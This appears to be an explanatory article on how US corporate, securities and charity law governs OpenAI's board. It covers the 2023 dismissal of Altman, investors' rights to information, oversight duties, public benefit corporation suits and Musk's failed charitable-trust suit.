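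Klaassen also relied on cases about directors who could have changed the make-up of the board if they had known what it was planning. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb calls such a person a "super-director". In one of these cases, a board called a special meeting and approved a share issue that took away a director's voting control of the company. The Court of Chancery undid the share issue because, with notice, the director could have used his votes to remove the other directors first. The Supreme Court found that these cases didn't help Klaassen, since the ones about corporations all involved special meetings, and it left open whether the cases are still good law.

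The cases would have been little use to Altman anyway. They protect a director's legal power to change the board, and he and Brockman, with two of the six votes, could not have replaced the other directors. Those four feared that Altman would persuade one of them to side with him, but the cases do not protect a director's chance to lobby the board.

Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the corporation, so they owe one another fairly little. A director is entitled to proper notice of special meetings and can inspect the company's records for purposes connected with the role. Directors have no general duty to tell a colleague what they are planning. They should not trick one another, but the remedy is uncertain if they do.

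### How much directors must know before they vote

Even a valid meeting can produce a decision that breaches the duty of care. The best-known example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share, well above the market price. He presented the deal to the board in 20 minutes at a special meeting. The directors had no written valuation and had not read the merger agreement, but they approved the sale after about two hours. The court held, by three votes to two, that they had been grossly negligent and could be personally liable.

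The directors went wrong by knowing so little about the value of what they were selling, with no emergency to excuse it, and not simply by deciding in two hours. A board that had studied the company for a month could have approved the same sale in ten minutes. The ruling is also relevant to surprise votes, because the Delaware Supreme Court cited it in a footnote to *Klaassen* for the point that the duty of care may limit what directors can do at a regular meeting, even one that needs no notice.

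The case alarmed directors and their insurers, and Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7), which lets a certificate of incorporation free careless directors from paying damages. Most large companies adopted such a clause. It blocks only damages, so a court can still set a decision aside. OpenAI's 2015 certificate doesn't contain one, although its bylaws allowed the corporation to insure directors and pay their legal costs and judgments. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees.

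These duties also bind a nonprofit's directors. An article in LegalTech News, written soon after Altman's return, cites a 1991 Delaware ruling that holds them to the standards developed for business corporations. The article gives reasons to doubt that OpenAI's board had properly considered the relevant information: Brockman's exclusion, the two interim chief executives in quick succession, and the directors' evident surprise at the reaction. It also suggests that the board used the phrase "deliberative review process" in its announcement to try to show that the directors had taken care.

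The directors could reply that section 141(e) entitled them to rely on the memo from Sutskever, their chief scientist, even though they had checked almost none of it. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale faulted their inquiry but not their authority to decide, and a court would probably have agreed. Gross negligence is hard to prove, and dismissing a chief executive is an ordinary task for a board and easier to reverse than selling a company.

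### Whether investors must hear first

These rules do not require a board to warn investors before it replaces a chief executive. Stockholders are entitled to notice of their own meetings 10 to 60 days ahead, but they do not normally choose officers. Even a stockholder with most of the votes has no general right to be told in advance. OpenAI's investors had an even weaker claim to notice because they had no vote at the nonprofit.

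Whether a board's decision was informed can still depend on whether it considered how investors were likely to react. LegalTech News doubts the board's care partly because Microsoft received only a few minutes' warning and the board apparently disregarded the employees' share sale. A careful director would want to know before voting if a supplier of money and computing power might withdraw. She could ask the investor, consult a banker or a lawyer, or think it through with her colleagues. An investor who wants to be consulted before the vote has to get that right written into a contract.

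## What must investors be told, and when?

Without a contract of that kind, investors mostly have a right to learn about decisions the board has already made. The main exceptions are matters on which stockholders must vote, such as most mergers. Stockholders normally have no vote on whether to release an AI model or hold it back. How much investors can find out afterwards, and how soon, depends on whether they invested in an LLC, a private corporation or a listed one.

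### Owners of an LLC

In 2023, OpenAI's investors held interests in LLCs. By default, Section 18-305 of Delaware's LLC statute, reproduced in Justia's *Access to and confidentiality of information; records* (2023), lets each owner obtain information for any purpose reasonably related to their stake. The operating agreement can set reasonable standards for what information owners get, when, and at whose expense. Managers can withhold trade secrets and any other information they believe in good faith would hurt the company if disclosed.

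An operating agreement can also remove the right to inspect a company's records altogether. Dana and Rick Bengson became owners of Elevate RCM Holdings by signing documents that bound them to its operating agreement. Under that agreement, each owner "irrevocably and unconditionally" waived any right to inspect the records, as far as the law allowed, according to the Court of Chancery opinion published by Delaware Courts. The Bengsons later asked to see the records, arguing that the statute lets an agreement "restrict" inspection rights but never uses the word "eliminate". The court held that owners can waive the rights, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC*.

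The power to eliminate fiduciary duties also affects what investors must be told, because those duties include a manager's duty to be candid with owners. The law firm Nossaman's *Lessons in LLC Governance* advises companies to draft such waivers precisely. Even a well-drafted agreement cannot excuse a bad-faith violation of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, according to the statutory text reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 18-1101*. Under this covenant, courts fill gaps in a contract with terms that the parties would plainly have agreed to, so it is little help to an investor whose contract expressly addresses information rights and gives her none.

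Because OpenAI never published its LLC agreement, outsiders cannot tell what information it promised Microsoft. But Microsoft learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

### Inspecting a private corporation's records

A stockholder in a Delaware corporation can demand to see its records under section 220 of the Delaware Code. She must make the demand in writing and under oath, state which records she wants and why, and have a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to her interest as a stockholder. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. Startup Company Lawyer's *What inspection and information rights does a stockholder have* (2008) recommends hiring an experienced attorney, because a company can reject a demand over a procedural mistake.

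Suspected wrongdoing can be a proper purpose if the stockholder has some evidence of it. Delaware's courts do not accept mere disagreement with a board's decision as one, so an investor who only thought a board had fired the wrong person would get no records.

Until 2025, stockholders could sometimes obtain directors' emails and text messages this way. Companies complained of the burden, and Delaware narrowed the section on 25 March 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Delaware Law Alert*, 2025). The statute now limits inspection to a closed list of records. The most useful are the minutes of board meetings, the materials given to the board in connection with its actions, and the last three years' annual accounts. The company can black out passages unrelated to the stockholder's purpose and restrict how she uses the rest.

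The law firm Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) describes two ways a stockholder can get records that are not on the list. If the company has no minutes or annual accounts, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. For any other record, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the record is essential to her purpose.

If OpenAI had been a private corporation in November 2023 and today's rules had applied, a stockholder with good grounds to suspect that the directors had breached their duties could probably have obtained the minutes of the vote, or an equivalent if no one had taken minutes. Ilya Sutskever's memo would have been harder to get. He sent it only to the outside directors, so the company could have argued that he never gave it to the whole board, and the exception for missing records covers minutes and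 accounts but not board papers. The stockholder would have needed to show a compelling need for both the memo and Altman's texts with Mira Murati.

Stockholders can still seek emails through the ordinary exchange of evidence once they sue, but many use section 220 to find out whether they have a case. The narrower version of section 220 remains in force. The law firm Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* reports that the court upheld other parts of the 2025 legislation in February 2026 but did not address the changes to section 220.

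### The public benefit report

A PBC must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least once every two years, under section 366 of the Delaware Code. The report has to cover four things:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- facts, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives
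- an assessment of its success

The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company assesses itself against them. The statute does not require an outside audit or publication, though a company can commit to either in its certificate or bylaws. A lab would not have to report a decision to delay a model for safety reasons, or not to delay it, unless the board had chosen a standard that covered such decisions. Even a frank report might reach stockholders almost two years after the events it describes.

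### What investors can get by contract

Venture investors rarely rely on these statutes. They usually ask for the information rights set out in model documents from the National Venture Capital Association, the American industry's trade body. Under these rights, the company sends its larger investors annual and quarterly accounts, sometimes monthly ones too, and a budget before each financial year begins. Investors learn a good deal about the company's money this way, but very little about what its directors are discussing.

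Consent rights give more warning, because the company has to ask before it acts. Typically it needs the preferred stockholders' approval to sell itself, issue shares that rank above theirs or change its certificate of incorporation. The model documents also include an optional clause that bars the company from hiring or dismissing executive officers unless a director chosen by the investors votes in favour. If Microsoft had held that right, it would have known about the plan to dismiss Altman and could have blocked it. A lab whose board is supposed to resist investors has an obvious reason to refuse such a clause.

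These rights normally appear in the certificate of incorporation or in an agreement with the investors. A Court of Chancery ruling in February 2024 cast doubt on agreements that leave a board too little to decide. Delaware's legislature responded that year with section 122(18), which lets a company promise stockholders such approval rights. Other stockholders can now inspect any agreement made under that provision, because the 2025 amendment added these agreements to the records covered by section 220.

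A seat on the board is the surest source of advance warning. At Allegro, representatives of the two investment firms helped plan Eldon Klaassen's dismissal, so the firms needed no notice of it. An investor can also ask for a board observer, who may attend meetings but cannot vote. Under the usual terms, observers receive notices, papers and written consents when the directors do, but the company can exclude them to protect legal advice or trade secrets, or if they have a conflict of interest.

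### Microsoft's observer seat

When OpenAI introduced its new board on 29 November 2023, it gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Microsoft had no seat of any kind from its first investment in 2019 until then, and it got this one within two weeks of the previous board's firing of Sam Altman, which had taken it by surprise.

An observer seat might not have prevented Microsoft's surprise. An observer would probably have received notice of a special meeting. But the directors' private talks were not meetings, and if the four had acted by written consent as the nonprofit's members, Microsoft would have had no meeting to attend. The directors could also have excluded an observer from a discussion in which Microsoft had its own interests.

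The seat also created a competition problem, because Microsoft sold AI products that competed with OpenAI's and an observer could hear OpenAI's plans for prices and new models. Regulators were already asking whether Microsoft had too much influence. In December 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority invited comments on whether the partnership amounted to a merger. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered both companies to hand over information about their dealings. By June the European Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, but it kept looking at the exclusive terms of their partnership.

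Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It told OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. The timing suggests that the regulators' interest also mattered. Three weeks later, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. In March 2025 the British authority decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control, and closed its inquiry.

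Apple had reportedly been about to get a similar observer seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI instead stopped having board observers and said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors. Investors get less from such meetings than from a seat, because OpenAI decides what to tell them and when.

### Listed companies

A listed company must publicly report certain events on Form 8-K, a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It has four business days to report most of these events. *How to Read an 8-K*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, lists the departure of a chief executive among them, under item 5.02.

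If OpenAI had been listed when the directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, the filing would have been due on Friday 24 November, a day later than usual because of Thanksgiving. The directors had agreed to take Altman back three days before that. Stock exchanges expect companies to release market-moving news promptly, so a listed company would probably have announced the dismissal sooner.

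Item 5.02 also requires little explanation. The company must disclose that the chief executive has gone, but need not say why. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, or is removed for cause, the company must briefly describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it.

SEC staff guidance (2017), since updated, shows that the item requires little disclosure before a decision. Discussing a resignation does not trigger disclosure, so a listed company's board could spend weeks planning to replace its chief executive without breaching the item. A company can also appoint a new executive and delay disclosing it until the public announcement. But removing an executive's duties counts as a termination, even if she keeps her title.

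Under item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents, the four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, not when the incident happens. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The theft of a leading model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would very likely qualify. Paying a ransom to get them back would not remove the duty to report. The company can delay only if the US attorney general decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing before the deadline. If the company asks for a delay and gets no answer, it still has to file on time.

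Form 8-K has no item for a model that turns out to be dangerous in testing. If no one has broken into the company's systems and no other item applies, the company can choose whether to report the discovery under "other events". It may have separate duties to governments.

### Telling one investor first

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") applies when a listed company shares material news with some people before telling the public. eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* requires the company to publish the news simultaneously if it shared the news intentionally, and promptly if it did so by accident. The rule covers news given to a broker, an investment adviser, a fund, or a stockholder who could foreseeably trade on it.

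Regulation FD makes it risky for a board to call its largest investor the night before it dismisses a chief executive. The board can do so lawfully if the investor expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, but the rule gives no investor a right to such a warning. The investor doesn't have to promise separately not to trade, according to SEC staff answers in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100* (2009), though insider trading law would generally stop it from trading. Some investors refuse these calls because they want to remain free to sell.

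### What the SEC changed in 2026

The SEC seems to have left these three rules in place in 2026, although it proposed to rewrite much else. As of July, Regulation FD had last changed in 2011. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists submissions from consumer groups, manufacturers and a bank on a petition to rescind the cybersecurity item.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rest of the reporting framework would stay the same. Haughey (2026), in *Securities Alert*, expected that many of the companies that switched would still announce their results every quarter.

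Another May proposal matters more for labs. It would exempt newly listed companies from the fullest disclosure rules for at least five years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). During that time they would not need an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls or an advisory stockholder vote on executives' pay. Even a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars when it listed could get this relief.

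On 13 November the SEC proposed narrowing the "named executive officers", whose pay a company must disclose, from five people to the chief executive and the finance chief. The change could also affect which departures companies must report on Form 8-K, according to National Law Review's *Early "Black Friday" Gift to Reporting Companies* (2026). Item 5.02 of the form would still cover chief executives, whatever their pay. But it covers some other executives only because they are among the best paid, so a lab might no longer have to report its chief scientist's departure. None of these proposals was final by late November, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027.

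### Fraud in private share sales

Anti-fraud law applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The main federal provision, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out something important. It does not generally require a company to volunteer information. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements.

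A share sale can turn a board's unannounced plans into a legal problem. If Thrive Capital's purchase of OpenAI employees' shares had gone through a few days before Altman's dismissal, and the sale documents had described OpenAI's leadership as settled, the buyers might have had a claim. Directors in that position can correct the documents or postpone the sale. They do not have to disclose their plans to investors who are neither buying nor selling.

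Soon afterwards, the SEC investigated whether OpenAI had misled its investors. It sent the company a subpoena in December 2023 and examined internal communications involving Altman, other officials and directors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors*. Some people familiar with the inquiry thought it a predictable response to the board's announcement that Altman had not been consistently candid, as OODA Loop recounted, and one said the SEC had not pointed to any particular statement of his as misleading. During the inquiry, OpenAI promoted the employees' share sale, which eventually valued the company at more than $80 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

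The SEC's inquiry was still open in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. A board spokesperson would not say whether the board would give the SEC WilmerHale's full report, according to The New York Times. No charges appear to have followed, and the SEC has not publicly explained how the matter ended. The SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone, so the absence of charges does not show that OpenAI's statements were accurate. WilmerHale's review does not show this either, because its finding on statements to investors covered the directors' reasons for removing Altman, not whether the statements were true.

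### Deadlines compared

Apart from notice of stockholders' own meetings, only contracts give investors a right to hear about a decision before the board makes it.

| Setting | What the company must disclose | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Whatever the operating agreement promises, or the statutory default if it is silent | Owners | As the agreement provides, or on reasonable demand |
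| Private or listed corporation | Records on the section 220 list | A stockholder with a proper purpose who asks | Five business days to reply, after which she can go to court |
| PBC | Progress on its public benefit | Stockholders | At least every two years |
| Company with a venture contract | Accounts and budgets, and plans that need consent | Investors with those rights | Accounts on agreed dates, and requests for consent **before** the company acts |
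| Listed company | A chief executive's departure | The public | Four business days afterwards |
| Listed company | A material cybersecurity incident | The public | Four business days after the company finds it material |
| Listed company | Material news it has given to a broker, fund or likely trader with no duty of confidence | The public | At the same time if intentional, promptly if accidental |
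| Any company selling securities | Whatever is needed to keep its statements from misleading | Buyers | By the time of the sale |

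## Who can challenge a board's decision afterwards?

An investor can ask a court to reverse a decision after the board has made it, or to make the directors pay for the damage. If the board runs a nonprofit, a state attorney general can do the same. Neither is likely to win by showing only that the directors made a bad decision.

### Stockholders in an ordinary corporation

When a board's bad decision makes every stockholder poorer, Delaware law usually treats the loss as the company's, so the right to sue over it also belongs to the company. A stockholder can use that right by bringing a derivative suit, in which she sues the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. She can sue for herself only if the directors injured her directly, for example by depriving her of a vote.

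A stockholder who owns a single share can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, provided she owned the share when the directors acted. Open Casebook notes that section 327, the provision on these suits, sets no minimum holding. It is harder to get past the board. Directors normally decide whether their company sues anyone, so she must either ask them to sue, which they nearly always refuse to do, or convince the court that asking would be futile. Under a test that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2021, in a case about Facebook's board, she must show that at least half of the current directors gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or are not independent of someone who gained from it or faces such liability. She needs specific facts to show this, and she usually has to get them through a section 220 request for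 company records, before the lawsuit gives her access to the company's files.

This test can protect directors who have already left. When Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, the new board had three directors, of whom only Adam D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him. If OpenAI had been an ordinary corporation, a stockholder who wanted to sue the old board over the turmoil would have had to persuade the new board to sue, or show that either of the other two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, was not independent of the defendants.

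If the case goes ahead, the court applies the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a stockholder overcomes that presumption, the judge upholds any decision that had a rational business purpose, without asking whether it was wise. Judges usually defend the rule by saying that they are no better than directors at running companies, and that directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would avoid risks that stockholders want them to take. A stockholder can overcome the presumption by proving gross negligence, as in *Van Gorkom*, or that most of the directors had a personal stake or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company.

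A plaintiff who proves gross negligence may still recover no money, because of the charter clause that protects careless directors. The clause also ends many cases early. In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges must dismiss claims against a director who has this protection unless the plaintiff alleges facts suggesting that this particular director was disloyal or acted in bad faith. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend the clause to senior officers, but it doesn't protect them in derivative suits, which are brought on the company's behalf. A chief executive whose gross negligence harmed the company therefore has less protection than the directors who supervised him.

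### The duty to watch for danger

Directors can also be liable for problems they failed to notice, and the charter clause does not protect them from this liability. The doctrine is named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Stockholders sued the directors for letting it happen. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that brought the company no money, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of serious problems reaches them.

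Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court settled that a plaintiff must prove the directors either utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or set one up and then consciously ignored the information it produced. Both count as bad faith, and therefore as disloyalty, which no charter clause can excuse. Allen had called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, and for two decades courts dismissed nearly every one.

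*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these claims more credible. Blue Bell Creameries makes little besides ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders. A stockholder, Jack Marchand, used section 220 to get the board's minutes. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The minutes did not mention the positive listeria tests that managers had known about for some time.

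The directors replied that the company had manuals, inspections and audits, as food regulations required. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because all of this was handled below board level. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, so the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it. The case later settled for $60 million. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

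AI safety would probably count as mission critical for a lab. Its models are nearly all it sells, and after one serious failure it could lose its customers and its licence to operate in some countries. The leaders of several labs have also said publicly for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe, so a director could hardly claim that the danger had never occurred to her.

A plaintiff could win that point and still lose the case, as happened in a suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds. Hackers had hidden malicious code in one of the company's products and used it to break into customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company and that the board had not discussed it for more than two years, but dismissed the claim. It reasoned that the directors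 had not let the company break the law, that they had given two committees responsibility for cybersecurity, and that a poor oversight system is not evidence of bad faith.

A stockholder lawsuit over a lab's release of a risky but lawful model would look more like the SolarWinds case than the Blue Bell case. Laws that require labs to publish safety plans or report incidents therefore help stockholders as well as regulators, because directors who knowingly let the company ignore such a law are in a much weaker position than directors who misjudged a risk.

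It would also be hard to show that a leading lab had no reporting system. OpenAI, for instance, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release. A plaintiff would instead have to show that directors received clear warnings and deliberately did nothing. Her best evidence would be the documents that safety staff sent to such a committee. She would also have to show that the company suffered a loss. If a model injured strangers without costing the lab any money, or nearly caused a disaster, the company would have no loss to recover through a derivative suit.

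The doctrine gives some support to directors who act on their doubts. Helen Toner has said that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In an ordinary corporation, directors who believed that about their chief executive would run a greater risk of this kind of liability by doing nothing than by dismissing him.

### Stockholders in a PBC

A PBC's stockholders face all these obstacles, and section 367 also requires them to hold a minimum stake if they want to sue to enforce the duty to balance. At a PBC worth $1.1 trillion, the 2% minimum would be worth $22 billion. While the company is private, only its biggest investors and perhaps a founder or two could sue alone. Stockholders may combine their shares, but 1,000 people with $10 million each would still have less than half the minimum.

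Once the company is listed, a stockholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue, or one share in every 550,000, rather than $22 billion. The dollar threshold is lower than the percentage threshold for any listed company worth more than $100 million. The stock is valued on the day she sues, so a stockholder who had just enough the week before can fall below the threshold if bad news cuts the share price.

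OpenAI was still private in May 2026 and worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. Greg Brockman, its president, had just valued his own stake at about $30 billion. He may be one of the few individuals who could meet the threshold alone, but he is unlikely to sue.

The threshold covers only suits "to enforce the balancing requirement". A stockholder who accuses directors of enriching themselves, or of ignoring safety warnings, could argue that she is enforcing the ordinary duty of loyalty, for which owning one share would be enough. A court might disagree if her real complaint was about how the directors weighed safety against profit.

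Even a plaintiff with enough stock would struggle to prove that directors had balanced competing interests badly. For example, a listed PBC's safety team might warn that a new model could help people make biological weapons, and the directors might read the warning and delay the model for six months, at a cost of $5 billion. A stockholder who wanted the money would have to show that no person of sound judgment would have approved the delay, which she could not do. If the directors read the same warning and released the model with extra filters, a stockholder who wanted the delay would probably fail for the same reason. A stockholder would have a better chance if the directors had never discussed the public benefit, or if several of them had an interest in a supplier or competitor that gained from the decision.

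The Delaware Code protects directors in two further ways. Owning stock in the PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she decides how to balance the competing interests. And unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance them has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the usual charter clause protects her from damages. A plaintiff could still ask for an order stopping the decision, but the judge would have to determine the right balance, and the statute does not rank the interests.

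Because the right to sue belongs to stockholders, most of whom invested for profit, a lab's board can probably expect more complaints about too much caution than about too little. Those complaints are also weak. Fried and Reiter observe that any fiduciary duties the self-appointed guardians of OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions may owe do not stop them from putting the mission before profit.

### Why attorneys general enforce the purpose of a charity

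The directors who dismissed Altman ran a nonprofit, which has no stockholders who could sue them. A charity holds its money for the public, which is too large and vague a group to sue as one, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. Other people have very limited rights to sue over a charity. Judges worry that charities would spend their money defending themselves if every citizen with a grievance could sue, and they generally hold that donors give up control of their money when they donate it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to become a for-profit company.

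An attorney general can investigate a charity, sue its directors and ask a court to remove them. But the office oversees many thousands of charities, and it mostly steps in when directors misuse assets or abandon the charity's purpose. It would rarely sue over a clumsily handled dismissal. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had far more influence over OpenAI in 2025, when the company needed their cooperation to restructure.

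California also lets a charity's directors, officers and members sue, along with anyone who has a contractual or property interest in its assets and anyone the attorney general authorises. Directors who lose a vote can therefore challenge the decision in court. In the leading case, *Holt* (1964), trustees of a college of osteopathy sued because their colleagues wanted it to teach conventional medicine instead. At OpenAI the directors were the only members, so no outsider could sue as a member. The three directors who left in November 2023 probably lost their right to sue by leaving.

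### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he had to sue as a donor. Between 2016 and 2020 he gave about $38 million, at first $5 million a quarter and later the rent for OpenAI's offices. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. He said OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken the trust and enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. He sought up to $134 billion, which he said should go to the nonprofit. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) also lists changes to OpenAI's structure and the removal of Altman and Brockman among his demands.

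In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She called it a toss-up whether a trust existed, but indicated she would have been inclined to stop OpenAI if one clearly did. She instead offered an early trial on the central claims, and Musk's lawyer accepted, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported.

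OpenAI then asked the judge to end the case without a trial. It argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk was not the donor anyway because he had paid through intermediaries. Some of the money had gone through donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose managers legally own the donated money. The donor can only advise them on where to send it.

The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026, in a ruling FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. California's courts had already let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship the university had not filled as promised. A standard summary of American trust law now also lists the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it. The intermediaries had passed the money on as Musk advised, and she thought barring him would leave many charitable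 trusts without anyone to enforce them.

Musk's donations could have created a trust only if he gave them for a specific purpose rather than for the charity's general purposes, though the specific purpose could be one the charity already pursued. The judge left the question of whether there was a trust for trial. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and few donors could match Musk's evidence of what he had asked for and what OpenAI had told him.

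Some of that evidence was awkward for OpenAI. In September 2017, Musk wrote that he would stop funding it unless it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and became a for-profit business three months later, "then it was a lie". After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there.

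Musk's difficulty was how much he had known, and when. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He replied that the change had been gradual, that nobody had told him about the transfer of staff and technology, and that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023.

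The trial began in April 2026. The jurors considered three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The evidence took 11 days and included former directors' testimony about November 2023. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict immediately.

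Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions on a claim once they found that it had been filed too late, so no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, whether Microsoft helped, or what remedy a judge could have ordered. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, welcomed the result and called the suit the work of a competitor who had not got his way.

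The result leaves donors in a difficult position when a charity changes gradually, because they have little evidence at the first sign of change and may run out of time to sue if they wait for proof. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim of this kind, so could still act in some cases where a donor no longer can.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He had no automatic right to do so immediately, because parts of his case were still undecided. These include claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law, which have little to do with what directors owe a charity. The judge has expressed doubts about the competition claims, but Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that one of her orders could still lead to a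 hearing on them. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal without waiting for the rest. By August she had not done so and he had filed no notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. (xAI, Musk's own AI company, did appeal to the Ninth Circuit in 2026, but in a different case, about trade secrets.)

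Musk would have difficulty winning an appeal, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when he should have known about the change is largely a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, DW reported. If Musk won, the appeals court would most likely send the case back to her to decide whether OpenAI had breached a trust.

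## Who can hold OpenAI's board to account now?

After Musk's defeat, OpenAI kept the structure it had adopted on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation, and a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, took over the business from the old LLC. Investors' profits are no longer capped. The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors, and the Foundation's own directors still choose one another, as they did in 2023.

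OpenAI originally planned, in December 2024, to make the nonprofit a minority stockholder that ran charitable projects and had no control over the business. Fried and Reiter trace the plan partly to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had made new funding conditional on an end to the profit cap. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been prepared to sue, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that he and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, obtained instead of suing.

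### What stockholders can do

The Foundation can replace the PBC's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from its Class N stock. Fried and Reiter cite a charter provision that gives a single Class N share a majority of the votes for directors, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. At the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned 47%.

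Stockholders other than the Foundation have only one power over the board, which is to remove directors. Removal requires two thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on the initial stakes, and assuming one vote per share, two thirds of those votes equaled just over 49% of the whole company. Stockholders other than the Foundation and Microsoft held only 47%, so they could not have removed a director without Microsoft's votes.

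Microsoft can probably no longer block a removal alone. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*). A 26% stake would then have been worth about $222 billion, but Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's holding at close to $200 billion in September, which suggests that new shares had diluted it to about 23%. If the sale diluted Microsoft in the same way, it no longer has the required third of the outside votes.

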